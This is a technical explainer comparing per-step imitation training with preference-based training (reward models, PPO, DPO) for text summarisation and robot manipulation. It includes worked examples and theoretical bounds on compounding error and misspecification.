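# Preference-based training versus per-step imitation for summaries and robot manipulation

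## The two ways of training and what separates them

Imitation training and preference-based training are two ways of fitting a model that builds its output one step at a time. In imitation training, the model learns to repeat what a demonstrator did at each step. In preference-based training, it learns from judgements of which of two finished outputs is better, or of how good a single one is. Developers of language models usually use both, starting with imitation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026) lists both among the standard methods for turning a raw language model into a usable one, along with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

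The case for adding preferences starts with the fact that people judge a summary as a whole and a robot by whether it finished the job, while imitation training adds up errors one step at a time. How much this mismatch matters depends on what the per-step loss measures, which many descriptions get slightly wrong.

Summarising Reddit posts is a common test case for language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models on posts whose writers had added their own short summary, and kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For robot manipulation, Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *OpenVLA*, built a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements. Each movement is described by seven numbers, three for position, three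 for rotation and one for the gripper. The model produces about six movements a second on one consumer graphics card, so picking up a mug in ten seconds takes about sixty movements.

In both cases researchers call the model a *policy*. It assigns a probability to every possible next step, given what has come so far. A complete summary or robot run is a *sequence*, which roboticists also call a trajectory, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt and the tokens so far as the current situation, and the next token as the action.

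The correspondence is imperfect because the situation after an arm moves depends on physics as well as the movement, and the mug may slide or tip. When a policy writes a token, the new situation is the old text with that token on the end.

### Fitting the demonstrations

A dataset for imitation training holds $n$ prompts $x^i$, each with a demonstrated output $y^i$ made of steps $y^i_1, \dots, y^i_T$. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the lowest total log loss:

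$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y^i_t \mid x^i, y^i_{<t})$$

Here $y^i_{<t}$ means the demonstrated steps before step $t$. A demonstrated step adds 0 to the loss if the policy gave it probability 1, about 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that this scheme is ubiquitous in practice and also underlies language modelling. Language researchers call it supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and roboticists call it behaviour cloning.

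The same formula applies to robot movements once they are converted to tokens. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues divided the range of each of a movement's seven numbers into 256 equal bins. The range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, so that a few extreme movements don't stretch the scale. They then reassigned the 256 least used tokens in the language model's vocabulary, one to each bin. Each movement becomes a sequence of seven tokens, and the model is trained to predict them with the ordinary next-token loss.

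A frequent complaint about imitation training is that it looks at one step at a time and ignores the sequence. Taken literally, this is wrong. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\log \prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

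Suppose a policy gives three demonstrated tokens the probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The per-token losses are 0.105, 0.693 and 0.223, which add up to 1.02. This sum is the log loss of the whole phrase, which has a probability of 0.36.

For the robot there is an extra ingredient, because the probability of a run includes the behaviour of the world:

$$-\log p_\pi(\tau) = W(\tau) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

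where $\tau$ is the run, $s_t$ the situation and $a_t$ the action. The term $W(\tau)$ collects the log losses of the starting position and of everything the physics did afterwards. The policy does not appear in it, so for a given set of demonstrations it is a constant, and a constant makes no difference to which policy comes out lowest. This is why Foster and colleagues can treat the step-by-step loss as maximum likelihood estimation over entire trajectories, and their mathematical results rest on it.

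The identity applies only to policies that assign a probability to each step. Some robot policies, such as π0, output continuous numbers instead. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026), a survey, contrasts π0 with OpenVLA. π0 uses flow matching, which means it learns to move random noise step by step towards a demonstrated action, and it is trained with a squared-error loss.

The imitation loss covers the whole sequence, but it measures only how probable the policy makes the demonstration. Each term takes the demonstrator's earlier steps as given, so training never covers situations that only the policy's own mistakes would lead to. The loss also penalizes a given low probability equally at every step, whether or not taking a different step from the demonstrator's would have done any harm.

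### A synonym and a wrong name

Suppose a demonstrated summary reads "My sister Maria is angry that I missed her wedding", and the post also mentions a cousin called Laura. Two policies each give probability 1 to every token in the summary except one. The first splits its probability evenly between "angry" and "mad" for that token, and the second splits it evenly between "Maria" and "Laura".

Both policies give the demonstrated token a probability of one half, so each has a loss of $-\ln 0.5 = \ln 2$, about 0.69, on that token and zero on every other. Their losses on the whole summary are therefore identical, but every summary from the policy that splits its probability between synonyms is fine, while half the summaries from the policy that splits it between names accuse the wrong woman.

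The loss can even rank the worse policy higher. If the synonym policy gives "mad" a probability of 0.7 and "angry" 0.3, its loss rises to 1.20, well above the 0.69 of the policy that gets the name wrong half the time, even though the synonym policy never writes a bad summary. One reason Stiennon and colleagues gave for moving away from imitation was that the likelihood objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing among synonyms.

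Per-step imitation can also penalize minor and serious errors equally in robot manipulation. Suppose the policy puts half its probability on the demonstrated action and half on a wrong one. The loss for that step is $\ln 2$ whether the wrong action is moving toward a neighboring bin while the arm is in mid-air, which hardly matters, or opening the gripper while it holds a mug over a tiled floor, which could break the mug.

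*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives a worse example, in which a car learns to drive near a cliff using DAgger. In this form of imitation training, an expert labels the correct step in situations the policy itself has reached. If the car goes straight over the edge, the expert just holds the wheel straight from then on, which is very easy to predict. A method whose loss counts only agreement with the expert may therefore learn to drive off the cliff, even if it collects data from the policy's own runs.

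In their remedy, the policy acts for a while, tries some action, and hands control to the expert, and the trainer records the total penalty over the rest of the run. The policy then learns to choose actions that lead to a low penalty. The method still uses imitation data, but its objective is close to that of reinforcement learning.

Log loss is defensible because a policy that matched a careful demonstrator exactly would not make mistakes in wording or names. If people write "angry" half the time and "mad" the other half, no policy can get its average loss at that token below $\ln 2$, so that loss does not indicate a fault. Nobody reading the post carefully writes "Laura", so more data or a bigger model should remove the loss from the wrong name. But weighting all mistakes equally does harm when the policy cannot fit everything and has to be wrong somewhere, which Ross and Bagnell describe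 as trading off inevitable mistakes poorly.

The defence also assumes good demonstrators. Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation puts probability on every demonstration, including the low-quality ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know that people believe it, but a perfect imitator would assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

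### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference-based training normally starts with a policy already trained by imitation, since raters need outputs worth comparing. Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries of each post from several sources, including the current policy, the imitation-trained policy and the original human summaries, and paid people to pick the better of two. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had done much the same with simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their raters watched two one-to-two-second clips and chose one, called a tie, or said they could not compare them, typically within three to five seconds.

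Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains and just as useful for learning. Judging also takes less skill than demonstrating, since a person who could never steer a many-jointed robot through a backflip can recognise a good one. Ratings of single outputs work too, and for robots the easiest rating to collect is often a record of success or failure.

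To turn choices into numbers, most methods use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring output $A$ to output $B$ depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

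If the summary with "Maria" scores 1.2 and the one with "Laura" scores 0.2, the gap is 1.0 and the formula predicts that 73% of raters will pick "Maria". Adding ten to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap, as with Elo ratings in chess.

The formula implies that a rater's chance of error falls toward zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps predicted agreement at 95%.

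A *reward model* is a network that learns the scores. Stiennon and colleagues took their imitation-trained summariser and added a layer that outputs one number for a post and a complete summary. With $y_w$ for the output the rater preferred and $y_l$ for the rejected one, its loss is

$$L(r) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is log loss again, applied to the rater's choice instead of a token. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks "Maria". If the rater picks "Laura", the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the two scores. For "angry" against "mad", raters who see no difference will split evenly, and the two scores will end up about equal. The training data now distinguishes word choices that matter to raters from those that don't, which token-level imitation could not do.

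A forty-token demonstration gives forty targets, while a comparison gives at most one bit. When two summaries differ in ten places, that bit does not show which difference decided the choice. The reward model has to learn this from many pairs, and Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 of them.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to search for the policy whose outputs score highest. The plan goes wrong if followed too eagerly, because the reward model is only reliable on outputs like those it learned from. Pushing hard on its score can find outputs that score well and read badly, which is reward over-optimisation. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

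$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new policy's outputs, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of summary and to keep its summaries close to those the reward model was trained on.

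This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Pretend that the "Maria" and "Laura" summaries are the only two possible, that the reference policy writes each half the time, and that $\beta = 0.5$. The score gap of 1.0 multiplies the odds by $e^{2}$, about 7.4, so the best policy writes "Maria" 88% of the time.

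The policy stops at writing "Maria" 88% of the time because the penalty on that summary rises as it becomes more frequent. At 88%, both summaries earn the same reward after the penalty, 0.92, so shifting further would gain nothing. With $\beta = 0.1$, the wrong name would appear about once in 22,000 summaries. That is excellent if the reward model is right about the name, but if it is wrong, the policy shifts just as strongly toward the wrong name.

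### PPO and its shortcut

The exact solution is no use directly, since nobody can add up $Z(x)$ over all possible summaries. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) approaches it by trial and error. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, before its use on language models. It repeats a short cycle: sample outputs from the current policy, score them, and make the steps that led to high scores more probable. The basic update direction is

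$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\hat A_t \,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla \log \pi$ is the change in the model's parameters that makes a step more probable. The *advantage* $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better or worse the result after that step was than the result expected under the policy before it.

For summaries, the reward model gives a single score at the end, and a second network, the value function, predicts that score from the unfinished text. If we ignore the penalty and assume the value function is accurate, the expected score just before the name is 0.7, halfway between the 1.2 expected after "Maria" and the 0.2 expected after "Laura". Writing "Maria" therefore has an advantage of +0.5, and writing "Laura" has an advantage of −0.5. Choosing "angry" or "mad" does not change the expected score, so the advantage there is zero, and the single score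 for the whole summary strongly affects how the model learns to choose the name but not the synonym.

Too many updates on one batch of samples can wreck the policy, so PPO limits how far they push each step's probability. With the usual setting of 0.2, a step that had probability 0.50 gets no further encouragement above 0.60 if its advantage is positive, and no further discouragement below 0.40 if its advantage is negative. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit or penalty.

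PPO on a language model means running a policy, a reference policy, a reward model and a value function together. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, does without the reward model and the sampling loop. They rearranged the exact solution so that the reward stands on one side:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

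The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the gap the uncomputable $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so the gap is zero and the loss on every pair is $\ln 2$. In the example with two summaries, once the policy gives "Maria" a probability of 88%, the gap is 1.0 and the loss on a pair where the rater chose "Maria" falls to 0.31. If 73% of raters choose "Maria", DPO converges to this policy, which also solves the penalised objective. If all raters choose "Maria", a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the policy keeps moving away from the reference for as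 long as training continues.

Each update raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, and the change is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. When two summaries differ only in the name, the tokens before it have the same context in both and cancel out, so only the name and the tokens after it contribute to the update.

The same loss works on robot runs. In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied it to OpenVLA by adding up the log ratios over all the steps of a run and pairing better runs with worse ones from the same starting position. They ranked the runs without human judges, using an automatic score that combined success, computed costs for each stage of the task, and the probability the policy gave the run.

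### Three changes at once

The imitation gradient has the same form as the PPO update, except that every advantage equals 1 and the steps come from demonstrators instead of the policy. Moving from imitation to preferences with PPO therefore changes three things at once.

Preference-based training differs from per-step imitation in three ways. First, it trains on bad outputs as well as good ones. Lambert describes this as showing the model which types of response to avoid, which a demonstration cannot do. Second, its data comes from the policy itself (*on-policy data*) rather than from demonstrators, so training reaches the situations that the policy's own mistakes create. Third, it scores the quality of the finished output rather than its likeness to a demonstration. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred their preference-trained summaries to imitation-trained ones, and any of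 these differences could have been responsible.

Nothing forces the changes to travel together, and several well-known methods make only some of them:

| Method | Learns from bad outputs? | Whose steps? | What gets scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation training | No | The demonstrator's | Likeness to each demonstrated step |
| DAgger | No | The policy's, relabelled by an expert | Likeness to the expert's step |
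| Imitating the policy's own best samples | No, a filter drops them | The policy's | The whole output, to decide what to keep |
| DPO on a fixed set of pairs | Yes | Usually an earlier policy's | The whole output |
| Reward model with PPO | Yes | The current policy's | The whole output |

Zhao and colleagues build their survey on a similar distinction between who produced the outputs and what form the feedback takes.

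Experiments that remove one ingredient of a training method at a time suggest that more than one matters. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared many methods and found that sampling from the current policy and actively lowering the probability of bad responses each tended to beat training on fixed data with plain likelihood. *Aletheia* (2026) found that, for models learning to judge computer code, imitating good responses from a fixed set trailed imitating the model's own fresh good responses by 13.6% for the smallest models and 8.6% for the largest. A method that also used bad responses did better than both at every size, although its data were only partly fresh.

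Other work attributes the difference almost entirely to fresh data. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) aimed to shorten a model's reasoning without losing accuracy. A supervised loss achieved this when the samples were continually redrawn from the current policy, but the same loss on a fixed dataset shortened the reasoning only modestly and hurt accuracy badly. Shortening reasoning is a narrow goal, so the result may not carry over to summaries.

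It is also odd that, in practice, preference training usually works better with a reward model and fresh samples than directly on the comparison pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model's information about human taste comes entirely from the comparisons, so sampling more text from the policy adds no new human judgement. They prove that the two methods produce the same policy under idealised conditions, where reward models and policies can express the same set of preferences.

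## Mathematical results on error build-up in text and other discrete steps

The oldest mathematical argument for letting a policy learn from its own outputs doesn't involve human preferences. One wrong step can take an imitation-trained policy somewhere the demonstrations never covered, where another wrong step is more likely. Researchers call this compounding error, and in text generation they call its cause exposure bias. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the number of steps.

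### The quadratic bound

Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$, averaged over situations the expert visits. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The probability that the policy makes at least one mistake during a run is at most $T\varepsilon$. In the worst case, it then incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step, for a total of at most $T$. Multiplying these two bounds gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

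With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, a policy whose mistakes did not spread would make one mistake per run on average. The bound allows 100, so it rules out nothing at these values, since a run has only 100 steps. A policy that slips with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers makes a mistake in 63% of runs and gets an average of 37 of the 100 steps wrong. The quadratic growth is clearer at a lower error rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps raises the same kind of policy's average number of wrong steps from 4.9 to 18.8.

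Something similar can happen in text. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a policy learns to predict each output from the correct previous one, and then has to work from its own. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

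which comes to about 29 for our numbers. A policy that has to keep copying the last of two possible symbols, and miscopies one time in a hundred, gives exactly this formula. Everything after a miscopy is wrong until another miscopy happens to put it right. Whether real language models drift this badly is a matter for measurement, not proof.

### How DAgger reduces the growth

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. It starts with ordinary imitation training. In each later round, the current policy runs the task, the expert labels the situations it reached, and the trainer fits a new policy to all the labels collected so far. After the last round, the trainer keeps the policy that did best in validation. Early policies can perform so badly that they get stuck in one place and fill the dataset with examples of it, so the expert may take some of the steps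 during the first few rounds.

The gain comes from measuring the error rate in the policy's own situations. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy's error rate in situations it reaches itself is $\varepsilon$, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

To prove this, Ross and colleagues compare runs in which the expert takes over after step $t$ with runs in which it takes over one step earlier. These differ by a single step of the policy, which adds cost only when the policy and the expert disagree, and then at most $u$. Summing over the run gives the bound $uT\varepsilon$. DAgger finds a policy that meets this bound to within a constant after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

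If a mistake takes five steps to correct, the extra cost in the running example is 5, compared with up to 100 before. This comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because the policy now has to handle a wider range of situations and its error rate may not stay at 0.01. If even the expert cannot recover, as when a car has driven off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

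In a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps of human driving, since the laps were similar and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the imitation-trained policy kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance, so the demonstrations never showed what to do right next to one.

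The gain was much smaller on the task closest to text, reading handwritten words letter by letter with the previous guess as a clue. Ordinary imitation got 83.6% of characters right and DAgger got 85.5%. A policy that ignored the previous letter got 82%, so there was little error to pass along.

### A bound without the horizon

The quadratic bound gives the worst-case performance gap between a policy and the demonstrator for a given error rate. Foster and colleagues instead bounded this gap in terms of $n$, the number of complete demonstrations used for training. With log loss, their bound does not depend on the horizon.

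Suppose a demonstrator always takes the same step in the same situation, and so does each policy in a list of candidates. If one candidate differs from the demonstrator at some point in a fraction $q$ of runs, the probability that $n$ demonstrations all fail to reveal the difference is $(1-q)^n$, which is at most $e^{-qn}$. With a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, there is less than a 5% chance that at least one candidate with $q$ above 0.17% matches every demonstration. This threshold is a fraction of whole runs, and it stays the same if the runs are ten times longer, because each demonstration then checks ten times as many steps.

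A per-step error rate doesn't show how errors are distributed across runs. If one step in a hundred is wrong, the errors could fill one run in a hundred or be spread so that most runs contain a mistake. A bound based only on the rate has to allow for mistakes in most runs.

Real demonstrators vary, so no candidate will agree with every demonstration. Counting disagreements then goes wrong. If a writer chooses between two synonyms almost evenly, the policy with the fewest disagreements always writes the slightly commoner one. Over twenty such choices it produces a single phrase where the writer has about a million. Log loss copes with variation because it adds up to the log probability of the whole output. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy $\hat\pi$ with the lowest log loss satisfies

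$$D_H^2\big(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\pi^*}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}, \qquad D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_{y}\big(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\big)^2$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the distribution over whole sequences that policy $\pi$ produces, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$ is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outputs in common. If the demonstrator always writes "Maria" and the policy writes "Maria" or "Laura" with equal probability, $D_H^2$ is 0.59.

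The proof is short. Take a candidate $\pi$ at squared distance $D^2$ from the demonstrator. For one demonstration, the expected value of $\sqrt{P_\pi/P_{\pi^*}}$ is exactly $1 - D^2/2$. For $n$ independent demonstrations the expectations multiply, and Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big[\pi \text{ fits the data at least as well as } \pi^*\big] \le \Big(1-\frac{D^2}{2}\Big)^n \le e^{-nD^2/2}$$

Summing this over all $|\Pi|$ candidates and setting the total to $\delta$ gives the bound. The number of steps does not appear because the argument uses only probabilities of complete sequences.

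For any quality score between 0 and 1, the policy's average can fall below the demonstrator's by at most $D_H$. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 0.058, whether the outputs are ten tokens long or ten thousand. If the demonstrator's outputs are the best possible under that score, the shortfall is at most $D_H^2$, which is 0.0034.

The assumptions matter more than the constants:

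- The class $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator. The proof needs this because it only rules out policies that fit worse than $\pi^*$, which is no help if $\pi^*$ is not available to choose.
- The size of $\Pi$ does not grow with the horizon. This is reasonable for a network that uses the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the horizon is back.
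- The demonstrations are independent, and the prompts at test time come from the same source.
- Training finds the policy with the lowest loss, and outputs are samples from that policy. Always taking the likeliest token is a different policy, which the bound does not cover.
- The score for a whole sequence has a fixed range. If every step can earn a point, the range itself grows with $T$.

A million candidates is also very few. A network with a billion 32-bit parameters has $\log|\Pi|$ of about 22 billion, so the bound, taken literally, is uninformative until there are more than 22 billion demonstrations. Finer measures of class size help, but the theorem is better evidence of how error scales with length than of how large the error is. It also does not settle how errors build up in continuous robot actions, where they can grow exponentially.

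### Paying by the label

Foster and colleagues also proved that, when methods are compared by the number of demonstrated runs they need, none can improve on log-loss imitation in general, even one that consults the expert interactively, as DAgger does. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, objected that runs are the wrong unit for this comparison, because an expert can label one situation without labelling a whole run.

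Their version of DAgger asks for one label per round, at a random step of the policy's latest run. Let $R$ be the largest total reward for a run, $u$ the reward lost to a mistake, and $C$ the cost of a fresh label relative to one step of an ordinary demonstration. For a deterministic expert inside the policy class, their guarantee is better than imitation's when $C$ is well below $R/u$. If a run has 100 steps worth a point each and a mistake loses five points, the advantage disappears once a fresh label costs about twenty times as much as a demonstration step. Using half as many labels, the method matched or beat imitation on several of four simulated control tasks, each 1,000 steps long.

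This result applies poorly to summaries. A policy cannot delete a token, so an expert who takes over just after "Laura" may be unable to save the summary. If a wrong name loses the whole score, $R/u$ is 1, and since a fresh label costs at least as much as a demonstrated step, DAgger's guarantee is no better than that for imitating demonstrations. The mathematical case for interactive imitation is therefore strongest where mistakes are easy to fix but unfamiliar to the policy, as they often are for a robot arm.

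### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

A model of limited size cannot reproduce everything people write, and a robot with one camera cannot copy a person who sees the whole room. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, asked what happens to the horizon-free result when the demonstrator is outside the class, which statisticians call misspecification. They looked for guarantees of the form

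$$D_H^2\big(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\pi^*}\big) \le C_{\mathrm{apx}} \cdot \min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2\big(P_\pi, P_{\pi^*}\big) + (\text{a term that vanishes as } n \text{ grows})$$

The minimum is the distance from the demonstrator to the best available policy, and $C_{\mathrm{apx}}$ is how many times worse the learned policy may be. For log loss, this factor grows in proportion to the horizon, even with unlimited data. It can be infinite if some candidate policy assigns zero probability to a demonstrated token.

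Suppose that one post in a hundred is in Spanish, that demonstrators summarise each post in its own language, and that training must choose between two policies. The *English-only* policy matches the demonstrators perfectly on English posts but gives each token of a Spanish summary a probability of 0.1. The *coin-toss* policy handles both languages but picks the sister's name at random in every summary.

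The coin-toss policy's loss is 0.69 per summary higher than a perfect policy's, however long the summary is. The English-only policy loses 2.3 on every Spanish token, an average of $0.023\,T$ over all posts. At 24 tokens this average is 0.55, so training selects the English-only policy. At 48 tokens it is 1.11, so training selects the coin-toss policy, even though that policy names the wrong woman half the time and the English-only policy gets 99% of summaries right. The squared Hellinger distances are practically the same at both lengths, 0.02 for English-only and 0.59 for coin-toss.

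The information needed to choose correctly is in the demonstrations. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a method from statistics, the $\rho$-estimator, brings $C_{\mathrm{apx}}$ down to a constant. It compares candidates in pairs, and in place of the logarithm it uses a function that stays between −1 and 1:

$$\tau(x) = \frac{\sqrt{1/x}-1}{\sqrt{1/x}+1}, \qquad x = \frac{P_\pi(y)}{P_{\pi'}(y)}$$

A Spanish summary can then count at most 1 against the English-only policy, whereas under log loss a 48-token Spanish summary counted 110. Averaged over all posts, English-only scores −0.16 against coin-toss (lower is better). The estimator selects the policy whose worst score against any alternative is lowest, so it selects English-only.

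The trouble is computation. The estimator has to search for a policy and for its toughest rival at once, using products over entire sequences, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore asked how much a practical method can recover:

| Method | Growth of $C_{\mathrm{apx}}$ with horizon $T$ |
|---|---|
| Plain log loss | Proportional to $T$ if no demonstrated token is too improbable; otherwise possibly infinite |
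| Log loss smoothed with the demonstrator's own probabilities | About $T$, with no condition on improbable tokens |
| Any method that adds up per-step losses | At least proportional to $T$ in the worst case |
| Learning blocks of $K$ tokens at a time | About $T/K$, at a computing cost that rises steeply with $K$ |
| $\rho$-estimator | Constant, but impractical |

Smoothing requires the demonstrator's probabilities, which are available when a small model learns from a large one but not when a model learns from people. The block method has a proof only for simple models with two possible tokens.

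They also proved that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm for those simple models can make the growth slower than every power of $T$, though growth like $\sqrt{T}$ remains possible. The assumption is that computers cannot efficiently find a hidden parity rule when some of the answers they see are wrong.

The barrier for per-step losses is less damaging than it sounds, because the construction behind it uses an extreme case in which the best available policy is at squared distance $2^{-T}$ from the demonstrator. At $T = 100$, multiplying that distance by a hundred still leaves it negligible. The result for plain log loss is more worrying because it doesn't need such an extreme case. The barrier doesn't apply to preference-based training, since that scores whole outputs and brings in new information. But these theorems don't show that preference-based training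 does better, and Rohatgi and colleagues list the value of extra information as an open question.

### Does the growth depend on the yardstick?

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the growth comes from measuring error with Hellinger distance. Training with log loss minimises the KL divergence between whole-sequence distributions, so they measure error in KL as well. With this measure, $C_{\mathrm{apx}}$ is constant if the ratio between the demonstrator's and the candidates' probabilities is bounded at each step. The error from limited data instead grows in proportion to the horizon $T$, and they prove that no method can avoid this. They consider this a good trade because more data reduces that error but not the $C_{\mathrm{apx}}$ term.

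At 48 tokens, the coin-toss policy is the better choice by KL, so training makes no error in choosing it, but readers of the summaries would disagree. Through Pinsker's inequality, KL limits how much quality a policy can lose, but the limit can be very loose. It allows the English-only policy a shortfall of up to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, when its true shortfall is about 0.01.

There is a better defence of log loss, which applies when imitation is only the first stage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study what happens when someone draws $N$ outputs from an imitation-trained policy and keeps the best. Success depends on whether good outputs turn up at all among the $N$, which they measure with the *coverage profile*:

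$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of demonstrations that the policy produces at least $N$ times too rarely, so lower is better. It is zero for the coin-toss policy for any $N$ above 2. With seven samples and a judge who can spot the right name, the coin-toss policy fails on 0.8% of posts. The English-only policy still fails on the 1% of posts that are in Spanish, since it would write a correct 48-token Spanish summary about once in $10^{48}$ attempts. The coin-toss policy is therefore the better starting point, although it was much worse on its own.

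Chen and colleagues prove that when the policy class contains the demonstrator, the policy with the lowest log loss has good coverage regardless of sequence length, although its KL divergence can grow with length in a one-parameter model. Ordinary gradient descent loses some of this advantage on long sequences, and normalising the gradients restores it. Their proof applies only to picking the best of $N$ samples, but coverage plausibly matters for preference-based training with PPO too, because it also uses samples from an imitation-trained policy.

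### Matching the demonstrator or answering well

All the imitation bounds so far guarantee quality through closeness to the demonstrator. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, point out that a question may have millions of correct answers and that a user needs only one. They assume that the rule for what counts as correct is simple, but place no limit on how complicated the demonstrator's way of choosing among correct answers can be. When the demonstrator is always right, this assumption is strictly weaker than that of Foster and colleagues.

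Maximum likelihood can then fail however much data there is. Suppose ten summaries are correct under one possible rule and eleven under another, with only one summary correct under both. Training with log loss chooses between two policies, each of which writes the summaries that are correct under one of the rules with equal probability. If the demonstrator always writes the shared summary, the ten-summary policy gives it probability 1/10 and the eleven-summary policy gives it 1/11, so training selects the ten-summary policy. If the eleven-summary rule is the true one, that policy is right 10% of the time, while always writing the shared summary would be right every time under either rule.

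Joshi and colleagues give a method that finds such safe answers by a weighted vote among the possible rules. After each demonstration, it discards every rule that would have rejected the demonstrated answer, then doubles the weight of each surviving rule that would have rejected the method's own answer. It does this without knowing whether its own answer was right, but the doubling still limits its mistakes to the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, or about twenty for a million rules. Each vote requires a search over all possible answers, which would be very hard for long text.

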